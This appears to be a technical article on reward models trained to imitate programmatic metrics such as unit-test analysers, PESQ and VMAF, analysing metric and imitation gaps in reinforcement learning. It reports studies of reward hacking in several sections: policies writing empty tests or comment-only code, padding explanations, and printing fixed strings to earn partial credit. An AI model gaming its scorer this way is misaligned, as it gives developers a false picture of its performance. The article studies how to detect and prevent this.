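# Compounded proxy error when a learned reward model imitates a programmatic metric

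## The metric, the learned model and the two gaps

A reward model is a neural network that scores another AI system's outputs so that the system can be trained to produce higher-scoring ones. Developers usually train reward models on human judgements, but sometimes they train one to predict a score that an ordinary computer program already computes, such as a code checker's result or a formula's estimate of how good a recording sounds. The program's score is an imperfect proxy for what the developers want, and the reward model adds errors of its own when it predicts that score. Compounded proxy error is the risk that a system in training will raise the reward model's score through either kind of error without getting better at its task.

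Speech researchers have worked this way since 2019, as de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues recount in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026). The practice is also used in programming. *BoostAPR* (2026) describes a code-repair system with two reward models trained on the results of test runs.

### Three scores and two differences

Intended behaviour, U for short, is what the designers want from the system. Usually only careful human judgement or real outcomes can measure it: whether listeners like the cleaned-up speech, say, or whether a set of tests catches bugs over the life of a project. The metric, M, is a fixed program that scores an output by explicit rules. The learned reward model, R, is a neural network that scores outputs, and in what follows it is one that developers have trained to predict M's score or M's ranking. For a single output y,

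metric gap = M(y) − U(y)

imitation gap = R(y) − M(y)

A positive gap means the stand-in scores the output too high. The subtraction only makes sense if both scores are on the same scale, which is rarely true when one of them is U. When people can say only which of two outputs they prefer, the metric gap appears as a pair that M ranks in the wrong order.

Exploitation, also known as reward hacking, is optimisation that raises a score through errors in the scoring rather than better behaviour. It depends on false positives, which are bad outputs with good scores. False negatives, which are good outputs with bad scores, instead cause training to discourage outputs the designers want.

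Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that metrics and reward models both score the quality of generated content, and that researchers used evaluation metrics as rewards for summarisation before reward models for human preference became popular there. For training, the important difference is where their errors come from. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, class compilers, tests and analysers as deterministic sources of reward, and warn that learned evaluators may drift as models change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, argues that a program that checks whether tests pass "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can", whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can find. This is right about the imitation gap, which is zero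 by definition when M itself supplies the reward, but using M directly does not change the metric gap.

### How a reward trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over outputs. Training repeats a loop in which the policy produces some outputs, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes outputs with better-than-expected rewards more probable and the rest less probable. The update uses only the reward, so the scorer can be a person, a program or a neural network.

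Developers usually train a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to score every output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the standard recipe, in which developers collect human preferences between outputs, train a reward model on them, and use it to score the policy's outputs. The recipe hardly changes when a programmatic metric replaces the people. The metric scores a batch of outputs, and developers fit the reward model to those scores.

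Most training of this kind also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and a frozen copy of its starting point. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that without some such restraint, a language model may exploit imperfections in the reward model and end up generating nonsense. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the penalty also keeps the policy close to the training distribution, where the reward model's predictions have the most data behind them. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point in pursuit of reward.

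### Four metrics

A static analyser inspects source code without running it and reports defects or poor style. Pylint is a common one for Python, and *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes its findings as one component of a reward. A unit test runs a small part of a program with known inputs and checks the result, and a common reward is the share of tests that pass.

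Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) predicts how listeners would rate a degraded speech recording by comparing it with the clean version. It aligns the two recordings in time and level, transforms both with a model of hearing, adds up the differences between them and maps the total onto a scale from 1 to 5. The International Telecommunication Union's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) specified it for narrow-band telephony. The union deleted the standard as out of date on 5 January 2024, but speech researchers still use PESQ as a benchmark.

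Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion (VMAF) is Netflix's score for image and video quality, on a scale from 0 to 100. It takes two measures of image fidelity and one of motion for each frame, and a regression turns them into a score (Aistov and Koroteev, 2023, *VMAF Re-implementation on PyTorch*). Netflix's standard library has no efficient way to compute gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust a network, but Aistov and Koroteev's PyTorch version does.

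Netflix fitted VMAF's regression to viewers' ratings, as Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VMAF v1*, so the metric is partly learned. It still counts as M because each published version is a fixed program that anyone can run.

### One system in full

*Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues, 2024) describes Reinforcement Learning from Static Quality Metrics, a method for making a language model write better unit tests for C# code. The model was Codex, an early OpenAI code model with 12 billion parameters. Codex wrote 100 tests for each of 62,103 methods (named blocks of code that a program can call) from 82 open-source projects. About 17% of the tests had syntax errors, 31% contained no assertion (the statement that checks a result), and 37% never called the method they were supposed to test.

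The metric is a tool named Quality Analyzer. It uses an open-source parser, tree-sitter, to turn the text of a test into a syntax tree, a nested outline of its statements and expressions. Without running the test, the tool walks the tree and records whether the code parses, whether it contains an assertion, whether it calls the method under test, whether it repeats an assertion, and whether it contains conditional logic or exception handling. Steenhoek and colleagues count the last two as "test smells", habits that make tests harder to maintain.

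For a single property, a test that does not parse gets a reward of −1, a test that parses but lacks the property gets 0, and a test that parses and has it gets 1. For several properties the rewards add up, so with two properties the total ranges from −1 to 2.

| Output | Reward for "contains an assertion" | Reward for "no conditional logic" |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not parse | −1 | −1 |
| Test with an empty body | 0 | 1 |
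| Assertion inside an "if" statement | 1 | 0 |
| Plain assertion | 1 | 1 |

Before any reinforcement learning, Steenhoek and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on a filtered set of tests that already had the desired properties. They had found that starting from the base model was unstable and produced repetitive assertions or comments, or empty tests. Next came the reward model. They took 10,000 pairs of a prompt x and a test y, scored each with the analyser, and trained a network to minimise the mean squared error,

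MSE = (1/n) Σ (M(xᵢ, yᵢ) − R(xᵢ, yᵢ))²

Squaring the error weights large misses heavily, so one miss of a full point adds as much to the loss as a hundred misses of a tenth of a point. The labels were lopsided, since only about 2% of Codex's tests contained conditional logic or exception handling, and a network can do well on such data by predicting the common label every time. Steenhoek and colleagues therefore discarded random examples from the over-represented groups until the labels balanced. They report that this improved the policy's convergence and the final quality of its tests. All the reward models reached near-zero error on validation data from separate code repositories.

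The last stage used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO started from the fine-tuned Codex and 1,000 prompts, and maximised R(x, y) minus a KL penalty.

The best configuration rewarded tests for both calling the method under test and avoiding conditional logic and exception handling. On held-out methods, 99.6% of its tests had correct syntax, compared with at most 90% of GPT-4's, and 0.03% contained conditionals or exception handling. Assertions appeared in 96.5% of its tests, 23.2 percentage points more than in base Codex's. Some of that improvement came from the earlier fine-tuning, whose examples all contained assertions. GPT-4 still wrote more comments and more descriptive test names.

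The analyser produced all these figures, and they show that optimising R raised M. Steenhoek and colleagues left it to future work to check whether the tests compile, pass or exercise more of the code.

### Why not use the analyser's score?

Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that the analyser could have supplied the reward by itself, but they give three reasons for training a network. A network is more general and extends to less well-defined rewards such as human feedback. It can learn to combine several quality metrics. It can also estimate a score for partial or syntactically incorrect code, where static analysis fails.

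These may be good reasons for some other project, but they barely apply to this one. The reward used no human feedback. It combined several properties by adding their scores, and the researchers had to compute that sum before they could train the network on it. A rule already gave incorrect syntax a score of −1. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* handles the same difficulty with Pylint, which is unreliable on code that does not parse, by calling Pylint only after the code has parsed.

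Steenhoek and colleagues did not test whether the network helped, which would have required a run with the analyser's score as the reward. The appendix covers rewards for single properties, for two properties in sequence, and for combinations of two, three and four, but all of these runs optimise a learned reward model. The method section makes clear that PPO maximises the network's prediction, although the overview describes using Quality Analyzer "directly in RL fine-tuning", which suggests that the analyser's score is the reward.

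### Both gaps in the same system

A test with an empty body tests nothing, but it parses and contains no conditional logic, so a reward for that property alone gives it the full mark of 1. Better training of the network cannot remove this mismatch, called the metric gap, because a network that reproduced the analyser perfectly would also give the empty test 1.

Steenhoek and colleagues found that the policy could collapse into writing only a narrow range of tests, such as empty ones, and they report that validation was critical to avoid this. They chose among saved versions of the policy by counting good and bad properties in newly generated tests. They do not say which property the collapsing runs rewarded, and the explanation depends on it. If the runs rewarded avoiding conditional logic, the metric itself favours empty tests. The analyser gives an empty test 0 for assertions, so if the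 runs rewarded those, the collapse would point to an error in the network or a failure in training.

The metric gap can arise without a learned reward model. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a vulnerability detector's output directly as a reward for PPO. When this was the only reward, the model began writing empty code or only comments, which left the detector nothing to flag. The researchers then added unit tests to the reward. A milder case appears in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code. Skopin and Kotelnikov found that static-analysis penalties alone bias small models towards shorter completions.

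The imitation gap arises because the network only approximates the metric. Its near-zero validation error was measured on tests like those Codex wrote before PPO began. PPO then changes the tests the policy writes while the network stays fixed, and the network's training does not ensure that it will score unfamiliar kinds of tests as the metric would. Even on familiar kinds, the network can have a small average error and still make large errors on rare tests.

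The results may contain an example of this. The best configuration had no reward for assertions, yet 96.5% of its tests contained one. No model that PPO trained on a single property exceeded 92.8%, including the one trained on assertions. Among those models, the one rewarded for calling the method under test wrote more tests with assertions than the one rewarded for assertions. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned a correlation. In their data, 34% of calls to the method under test are inside an assertion, so a network trained to score only calls might have come to favour assertions too. If so, R rewarded assertions even though M did not, and the researchers happened to want assertions.

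A simpler explanation is that the network makes no error. A policy that writes more calls will also write more of the assertions that commonly wrap them, whatever supplies the reward. The near-zero validation error somewhat supports this explanation, since any bonus on ordinary tests would have to be small. One could decide between the two explanations by running the analyser on the policy's final tests and comparing R with M separately for tests with and without assertions. Steenhoek and colleagues do not report this comparison.

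### What running the metric can reveal

That comparison would have been easy, because anyone who has the metric can measure the imitation gap on any output by running the program and taking the difference between its score and the learned model's. Running M gives only one of the two terms in the metric gap. The other, U, has to come from human judges or from what happens when someone uses the output.

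For example, De Oliveira and colleagues studied a speech-enhancement model trained with a network that predicts PESQ, and compared the network's average prediction with the average true score. The familiar recordings in the table come from the dataset used to train both networks.

| Recordings | Network's prediction | True PESQ | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dataset, enhanced | 3.34 | 3.42 | −0.08 |
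| Unfamiliar dataset, enhanced | 1.75 | 2.16 | −0.41 |
| Familiar dataset, noisy original | 2.45 | 1.97 | +0.48 |
| Unfamiliar dataset, noisy original | 1.61 | 1.24 | +0.37 |

On enhanced speech, the gap is about five times as large for the unfamiliar dataset, which de Oliveira and colleagues attribute to the limited size and noise range of the training data. The network's training loss covers clean and enhanced speech but not unprocessed noisy speech, and its scores for noisy speech are too high even on the familiar dataset. These are differences between averages, so errors in opposite directions on individual recordings may cancel. Producing the whole table required no listeners, only a run of the PESQ program.

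To study the metric gap, the same researchers had twelve audio experts each compare 56 pairs of recordings in a soundproofed booth. Part of the experiment tested three versions of a second enhancement model, which differed in how much weight training gave to a differentiable rewrite of PESQ. No learned predictor was involved. On the familiar dataset, the model scored 2.91 with no weight on PESQ and 3.73 with the heaviest weight, a large gain on a five-point scale. Listeners preferred the versions in the opposite order. A statistical ranking of all the comparisons gave the version without PESQ a strength of 0.534, the middle version 0.371 and the heaviest 0.095.

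U is as easy to compute as M only in settings that researchers build for the purpose. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain the decisions of access-control rules that allow or block an action. The rules cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of reasons behind each decision, so the faithfulness of an explanation can be computed exactly. The researchers then trained the model on deliberately flawed scorers while also recording the exact score. One flawed scorer ignored irrelevant reasons. Its score ended at 0.940 on held-out cases, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 as the model padded its explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues stress that, with the flawed score alone, a rising reward looks the same whether the model is improving or exploiting the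 scorer.

In research on human feedback, the reward model imitates people, who cannot score every output on demand, so researchers cannot readily measure even the imitation error. To study it, Gao and colleagues (2023) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and had a smaller one imitate it. Developers who train a network to imitate a programmatic metric need no such substitute, because they already have the program.

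They do need outputs that the program can score. Pylint's findings mean little on code that does not parse, and tests take time to run. PESQ requires the clean original recording, which researchers have when they added the noise themselves but not when they are scoring a phone call over a bad line.

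## Deciding whether the metric needs a learned substitute

Using the metric itself as the reward leaves no imitation gap, so a developer needs a reason to train a network in its place. There are eight common reasons, and a developer can test whether each applies before training anything. Some turn out not to apply once the developer examines how the training algorithm uses the reward.

### Gradients

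Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change a score. If a network with weights θ turns an input x into an output y, the chain rule gives

∇θ M(y) = (∂M/∂y) · (∂y/∂θ)

so the metric needs a useful derivative with respect to the output. A test suite has none, because a small edit to a program either flips a test's result or leaves it exactly as it was. PESQ's reference program does not supply one either, which is why speech researchers began training networks to predict it. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained an enhancement model through such a network and gained 0.18 PESQ points over a model trained to minimise mean squared error.

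Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, do without ∂M/∂y. They maximise the policy's average score,

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) M(x, y)

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with output y. Only these probabilities depend on θ. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

∇θ J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) M(x, y) ∇θ log π_θ(y|x) = E[M(x, y) ∇θ log π_θ(y|x)]

with the average taken over the policy's own outputs. To estimate it, the training program samples some outputs, multiplies each one's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. The metric contributes a number and never a derivative.

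Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and writes a passing program with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the metric M is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The derivative of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, so a passing sample contributes 1 − p to the gradient estimate and a failing one contributes 0. The average contribution is p(1 − p), which is exactly the slope of the pass rate, so the estimate is correct on average even though a pass/fail score has no slope of its own. The estimate is also noisy, because at p = 0.2 the true slope is 0.16, but about four samples in five contribute 0 and the rest contribute 0.8.

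This is an old technique. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes its use to optimise BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that score translations and summaries by their overlap with a reference text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists physical robots and non-differentiable verification rules among the reward sources the technique can handle. So a metric's lack of a derivative is no reason to learn a reward model for a language model trained with PPO. PPO also treats a reward model's score as a plain number, so the unit-test system of Steenhoek and colleagues never used the derivative that its reward model could have supplied.

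The reason is stronger in speech enhancement, where the output is a continuous signal and backpropagation can run from the score to the weights. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared the two routes in *MetricGAN*. A model trained with an ordinary loss averaged a PESQ of 2.033 on their test recordings. A policy-gradient method that used PESQ itself reached 2.098, and backpropagation through a network that they kept retraining to predict PESQ reached 2.133. The policy-gradient method was very sensitive to its settings and had to start from the ordinary model, but it achieved about two thirds of the learned network's gain.

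A developer can also rewrite the metric so that it has usable derivatives. Most of PESQ consists of filters, transforms and sums that standard software can differentiate, and the trouble comes from its hard cut-offs. For example, PESQ ignores any loudness difference d smaller than a masking threshold z. Its derivative there is zero, so nearly clean speech gives training nothing to work with. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HAMMER*, let a little of the difference through:

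d′ = sgn(d) · [max(|d| − z, 0) + 0.05 · min(|d|, z)]

The slope below the threshold is now 0.05 instead of 0, and the researchers softened the other cut-offs similarly. SEMamba, an enhancement model trained with a learned PESQ predictor, scores 3.55 on a standard benchmark. The same architecture scored 3.58 when trained with the softened formula. The difference is too small to show that the formula is better, but the result does show that the learned predictor wasn't needed to reach that score. Two of the researchers, Szu-Wei Fu and Yu Tsao, had helped introduce the learned predictor in 2019.

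VMAF is a similar case. Aistov and Koroteev found published claims that it is not differentiable, but no precise explanation of them. VMAF does have points with no derivative, but so does ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, and training software uses a one-sided derivative there. Their rewrite of VMAF gave scores within about 0.01 points of those from Netflix's program across 79 videos, on a 100-point scale.

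A differentiable rewrite of the metric also has a small imitation gap, but it is fixed code that anyone can inspect, and it may work better on unfamiliar data. When de Oliveira and colleagues tested on a dataset unlike the training data, adding a learned PESQ predictor to one model's training lowered its true PESQ from 2.21 to 2.16. Adding a differentiable rewrite to a different model's training raised its PESQ from 1.85 to 2.32. Neither approach addresses the metric gap, and listeners preferred the versions of both models trained without the PESQ term.

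### Pass/fail scores

The example above also shows what goes wrong when success is rare. At p = 0.01, 99 samples in 100 contribute nothing. The problem is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and compares them with one another. Output i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (Mᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

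where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every output fails, each score equals the mean, every weight is zero, and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. The same happens if every output passes. For G independent outputs that each pass with probability p, the chance of a uniform group is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With groups of eight, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.05. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that 18.34% of groups of eight received no reward at all under a pass/fail score.

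A learned score would almost always differ between the eight outputs. But if M is 0 for all of them, every difference in R comes from the imitation gap. Those differences may reflect how close each output came to passing, or they may reflect length or style, and the metric's labels for that group can't show which. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that replacing the checker with a learned score leads the policy to over-optimise the score, and recommends using the learned score only where the checker is uninformative.

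The obvious alternative to a learned substitute is to make the metric graded, and many metrics already are, including PESQ and the unit-test analyser. The evidence on whether grading helps is mixed. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Cagliero et al., 2025) found a small benefit for models that write SQL database queries. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) found no reliable benefit for programming. *ACE-SQL* (2026) reports a smaller gain with grading than without it, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2025) found that grading did serious harm on exam questions.

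| Task | What the graded rule measures | Pass/fail reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing SQL queries (7-billion-parameter model) | Overlap with the correct rows and columns | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Programming (main experiment) | Share of tests passed | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Choosing database columns | Coverage of the needed columns, less noise | +2.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Exam mathematics | Word overlap with the reference answer | 57.2% | 41.7% |

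Across the four set-ups that Li and colleagues tried, grading programs by the share of tests they passed changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.3 percentage points. The signal was richer, with at least three different scores in 77.5% of the groups that had any variation. But the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force solution can pass many tests without leading to a correct program, while a program that needs only one small fix can fail most of them. Training on these scores pushed the policy in directions that partly cancelled out.

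The mathematics result has a simpler cause. The graded rule divided the number of shared words by the total number of distinct words, so a correct answer with a few extra words lost marks. After training, the model scored below its untrained score of 43.4%. In *Agnostics* (2025), a rule gave 0.2 points to programs that ran without crashing but printed the wrong output, and models learned to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Graded scoring widened the metric gap in both cases, but a developer can at least see the offending marks in the rule and delete them.

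Another option is to keep the score and change the training prompts. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, drew 24 candidate prompts at each step, predicted the policy's chance of success on each, and trained on the six with predictions nearest to one half plus two random ones. For the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, although doubling the initial learning rate achieved nearly as much. The learned predictor only chooses prompts, and the original checker still scores the answers, so the policy earns no reward by exploiting the predictor's errors.

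When every attempt at a task fails, Jiang, Xin and colleagues (*AgentOmnia*, 2026) restart the policy partway along a known solution, and they move the starting point further along until some attempt succeeds. As the policy improves, they move the starting point back toward the beginning. This method requires a known solution and a deterministic environment.

### Running cost

A network saves time only if it runs faster than the metric by enough to repay its own training. Let c_M and c_R be the costs of scoring one output with the metric and with the network. Let n be the number of outputs that the metric must label first, T the cost of training the network on them, and N the number of outputs scored during the whole run. If c_M is larger than c_R, the network is cheaper when

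N > (n · c_M + T) / (c_M − c_R)

Suppose the metric takes 10 seconds to score an output and the network takes 0.1 seconds. If the developer labels 10,000 outputs with the metric and training takes an hour, the network saves time overall after scoring about 10,500 outputs, which a large run soon exceeds. If the metric takes a thousandth of a second, the network never saves time.

Many metrics are closer to the fast end. Parsing a short program or comparing two numbers usually takes far less computation than running a network with billions of parameters once. Even VMAF is competitive in speed. Aistov and Koroteev timed their version at 30.4 milliseconds for a pair of high-definition images, while two versions of LPIPS, which compares images through the internal features of a neural network, took 32 and 522 milliseconds.

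Learned scores have become slower because many now come from language models that write an assessment before giving a mark. In July 2026 Jiang and colleagues reported that "generative reward computation has emerged as a primary throughput bottleneck". Their system applies rules wherever it can match an answer directly, and it calls a language-model judge when a rule fails to run or a criterion is hard to match. The programmatic check is fast and the learned judge slows training, so speed, the usual argument for a learned substitute, here favors keeping the check.

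A smaller network reduces scoring time, but it does not restore the original argument, because a developer who already has a rule that runs quickly can do without a learned model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes its assessments with a small classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Scoring during training took 84,662 seconds for the judge and 8,046 for the classifier. These totals add up calls that can run at the same time, so they overstate the difference in waiting time.

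If the metric really is slow, the decision depends on how long training waits for it. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a scheduler that scores outputs while the policy is still generating others, which made training on three models 1.18 to 1.48 times faster than waiting for the scores. Papicchio and colleagues cached query results so that repeated queries did not have to run again. A learned substitute becomes reasonable when training still spends much of its time waiting for the metric after measures like these.

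### Missing inputs

Many metrics need more than the output itself. PESQ needs the clean recording, and an answer checker needs a reference answer. A network can learn to estimate a metric without these extra inputs. *Deep Noise Suppression Maximizing Non-Differentiable PESQ Mediated by a Non-Intrusive PESQNet* (2021) describes a network that estimates PESQ without the clean recording. Training still requires clean recordings, because it compares the network's estimates with true PESQ scores.

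The need for a learned substitute therefore depends on whether the metric's inputs are missing for the outputs that the policy produces during training. Usually they are available, for instance because developers chose problems that came with tests. Training rarely requires scoring partial code either, because PPO and GRPO normally use scores for finished outputs.

Some training data, such as recordings of real calls, lack the inputs the metric needs. A developer can either limit the metric to examples that have them or pay people to write the missing tests and answers. A network could score the remaining examples, but its imitation gap on them would be unknown because nobody can run the metric there for comparison.

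### Coverage

A metric may be unable to judge an answer even when it has all its inputs. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics exam questions they examined had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. Among exam questions from many subjects, the share was 45.4%. A rule that looks for the reference text inside the answer will reject a correct explanation that is worded differently.

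They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model for such questions. In one comparison, a policy trained with it scored 63.0% on mathematics, compared with 58.5% for a policy trained with the rule. With 100,000 training examples the gap was larger, at 65.0% to 51.7%. These results support using a learned reward, but the reward model was trained on labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reference answers, so it did not imitate the rule. The same large model graded the final results, which may favour a policy trained on its judgements, although its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The test also put the rule at a disadvantage because the mathematics reference answers were long, averaging between 34 and 54 words.

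A network trained on the metric's scores would have no labels for questions the metric cannot judge, so it would score them by extrapolation. Extending coverage to those questions requires labels from a better source than the metric, and the model may then learn that source's errors.

The questions a rule can check are often enough. If the 60.3% figure holds across the 773,000 mathematics questions that Su and colleagues collected, a rule could check about 466,000 of them, far more than the 30,000 used in their main experiments. Singh and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers so that a rule could check them. A policy trained this way gets no practice on other kinds of question, so a developer who cares about those should send them to people or a separate judge and keep the rule for the rest.

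### Learning past the metric's mistakes

A network sometimes smooths out errors in its labels, which raises the hope that R will end up closer to U than M is. Suppose the metric's score is

M = U + b + e

where b is an error that recurs in similar outputs and e is an error that averages to zero among them. A network that minimises squared error tends towards the average score of the outputs that it treats as alike, and that average is U + b. It removes e and learns b. A test that fails at random now and then contributes to e, so a network may well improve on it. An analyser that gives full marks to empty tests contributes to b, which is the kind of error that a policy can exploit repeatedly.

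Su and colleagues' results offer little support for the hope that a learned reward model will train a better policy than the teacher it imitates. On the multi-subject questions, the policy trained with their small reward model scored 31.2% under one algorithm, compared with 30.3% for the policy trained with the large teacher. Under another algorithm, it scored 30.0%, compared with 30.6% for the teacher's. The teacher graded the policies in both comparisons.

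A developer can check whether a network has improved on its metric by collecting the outputs on which R and M disagree most and having people judge them without seeing either score. If the judges agree with M, the network has only added errors. If they agree with R, their judgments may show how to repair the metric instead of replacing it. Singh and colleagues used a checker that accepted the last number in a solution when the final answer was not in the required box, and their models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter rule stopped this without lowering accuracy. Netflix similarly released a variant of VMAF that gives less credit for sharpening, after people found that sharpening raised the score.

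### Several metrics and existing software

Training requires a single number, so a project with several metrics has to combine them, and arithmetic is enough to do this. *Multi-CMGAN+/+* (2023), for instance, describes a speech enhancer trained towards two metrics, PESQ and another quality score. As an example of combining scores, Papicchio and colleagues weighted a query's correctness at 0.85 and split the remaining 0.15 between two format checks.

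Making one reward conditional on another can work better than adding them together. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) describes a model that earns one reward for finding the right database tables and columns and another for writing a correct query. Accuracy was 52.7% when the model could earn the first reward regardless of the query. It rose to 64.0% when the model earned that reward only if the query was correct, with partial credit for selecting too many columns. A learned combination makes sense when people have judged enough outputs to fit the weights, as viewers did for VMAF. A developer can then freeze the fitted combination and use it as a new metric.

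The training algorithm needs only a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, and a few lines of code can wrap the metric in such a function. This holds even when the training software is designed for a reward model and a network may look like the easier option. Su and colleagues ran the same three algorithms with rewards from rules and with rewards from networks.

### Training or deployment

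Four circumstances can justify a learned reward during training: backpropagation needs a derivative and the metric can't be rewritten to provide one, the metric is too slow even with parallel scoring, the training data lacks the metric's inputs, or a better teacher can label tasks the metric can't score. The case is weaker when every output fails the metric, since changing the prompts or the grading may solve that. Using a learned reward to correct the metric requires evidence from human judges first. Combining scores or fitting the training software doesn't require a network.

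Other needs arise only at deployment, when an app may have to estimate the quality of a live call, rank half-written code, or respond before a test suite could finish. A network is often the right tool for these tasks, and its errors do less damage because the policy is no longer being trained against it. A developer can build that network and still train the policy on the metric.

| Reason | Test of whether it applies | Way to keep the metric | Risk added by replacing it |
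|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Does training send derivatives through the score? | Use a policy gradient, or rewrite the metric in differentiable form | The network's slope may point away from a better metric score |
| Smoothness | What share of groups receive identical scores? | Grade the metric, choose prompts of medium difficulty, or give a head start | Among outputs that all fail, only the imitation gap separates them |
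| Cost | How long does training wait for the metric, and is a forward pass faster? | Score in parallel with generation, and cache results | The network may be slower, and checking it still requires the metric |
| Missing inputs | Are they missing during training, or only in use? | Train on examples that have them, or create them | Nobody can measure the imitation gap on the affected examples |
| Coverage | What share of tasks can the metric judge? | Train on that share, and send the rest to people or a separate judge | The network extrapolates, or copies a new teacher's errors |
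| The metric's mistakes | Do people side with the network where it and the metric disagree? | Repair the rule | The network learns the recurring errors and adds others |
| Several metrics | Are there human judgements from which to learn the weights? | Use a weighted sum or conditions | Errors in one more model, with no new information |
| Existing software | Does the software accept any function that returns a number? | Wrap the metric in such a function | An imitation gap accepted for convenience |

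## Code generation with learned rewards and with test results

Several groups have trained code-writing policies both on test results and on reward models that had learned to predict those results. The learned rewards produced better policies in some comparisons and worse ones in others. Where they produced better policies, the reward model had usually used information from outside the tests, which makes the gains hard to interpret.

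### DeepSeek's change of approach

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, June 2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a code model trained with GRPO on about 40,000 programming and mathematics prompts. Every programming prompt came with tests, but some had only a few, so a wrong program could pass. The researchers therefore trained a reward model on the test results and used its score as the reward instead of the raw results. On two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, this policy did better than one trained on the raw results, though they published the comparison only as a graph.

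DeepSeek's later flagship models used test results, rather than a learned reward model, to reward code. The technical report on V3 (December 2024) describes using rules as the reward wherever a rule can check the answer, including tests for programming problems, because rules are harder to manipulate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, did the same on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large training runs, and because retraining the reward model would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's first five authors were all core contributors to DeepSeek-R1, so the two papers don't simply reflect a disagreement between teams.

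DeepSeek-R1 used reward models for general requests, such as creative writing, where no rule applies. The researchers used them only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to exploitation of the reward models. Those models were trained on preferences between answers, so this is only indirect evidence about a reward model trained on test results.

Guo and colleagues addressed thin test coverage by generating better tests. They collected 7,655 competition problems whose original tests were not public, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generate test cases. They threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught faults in known incorrect solutions. Better tests narrow the metric gap directly, whereas a network trained on the results of thin tests can narrow it only under certain conditions.

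### When a model can outperform its labels

Suppose every correct program passes its tests, and so do 20% of wrong programs. A network trained to predict the test result learns the probability of a pass, given the features it can detect in the code. If nothing in the code distinguishes the wrong programs that pass from those that fail, the network's best prediction for any wrong program is 0.2.

| Program | Test result | Learned score, passes unpredictable | Learned score, passes follow a pattern |
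|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but passes (20 in 100 wrong programs) | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong and fails (80 in 100 wrong programs) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If wrong programs pass the tests unpredictably, the reward model ranks every correct program above every wrong one, whereas the tests score some wrong programs as highly as correct ones. If the wrong programs that pass share a recognisable pattern, the model learns to reward that pattern, and may do so even on problems whose tests would have caught the fault.

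*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of this pattern. One synthetic problem is to count the ways to plant a flowerbed of 2n − 2 spaces so that it contains exactly n successive flowers of the same type. The problem allows n from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at 9, so a program that tries every arrangement passes them all. That program explores roughly 2^(2n−3) branches, which is about 33,000 for n = 9 and more than 10^17 for n = 30, so it would never finish on the larger inputs. Brute-force code is easy to recognise, and a network trained on these labels could learn to favour it.

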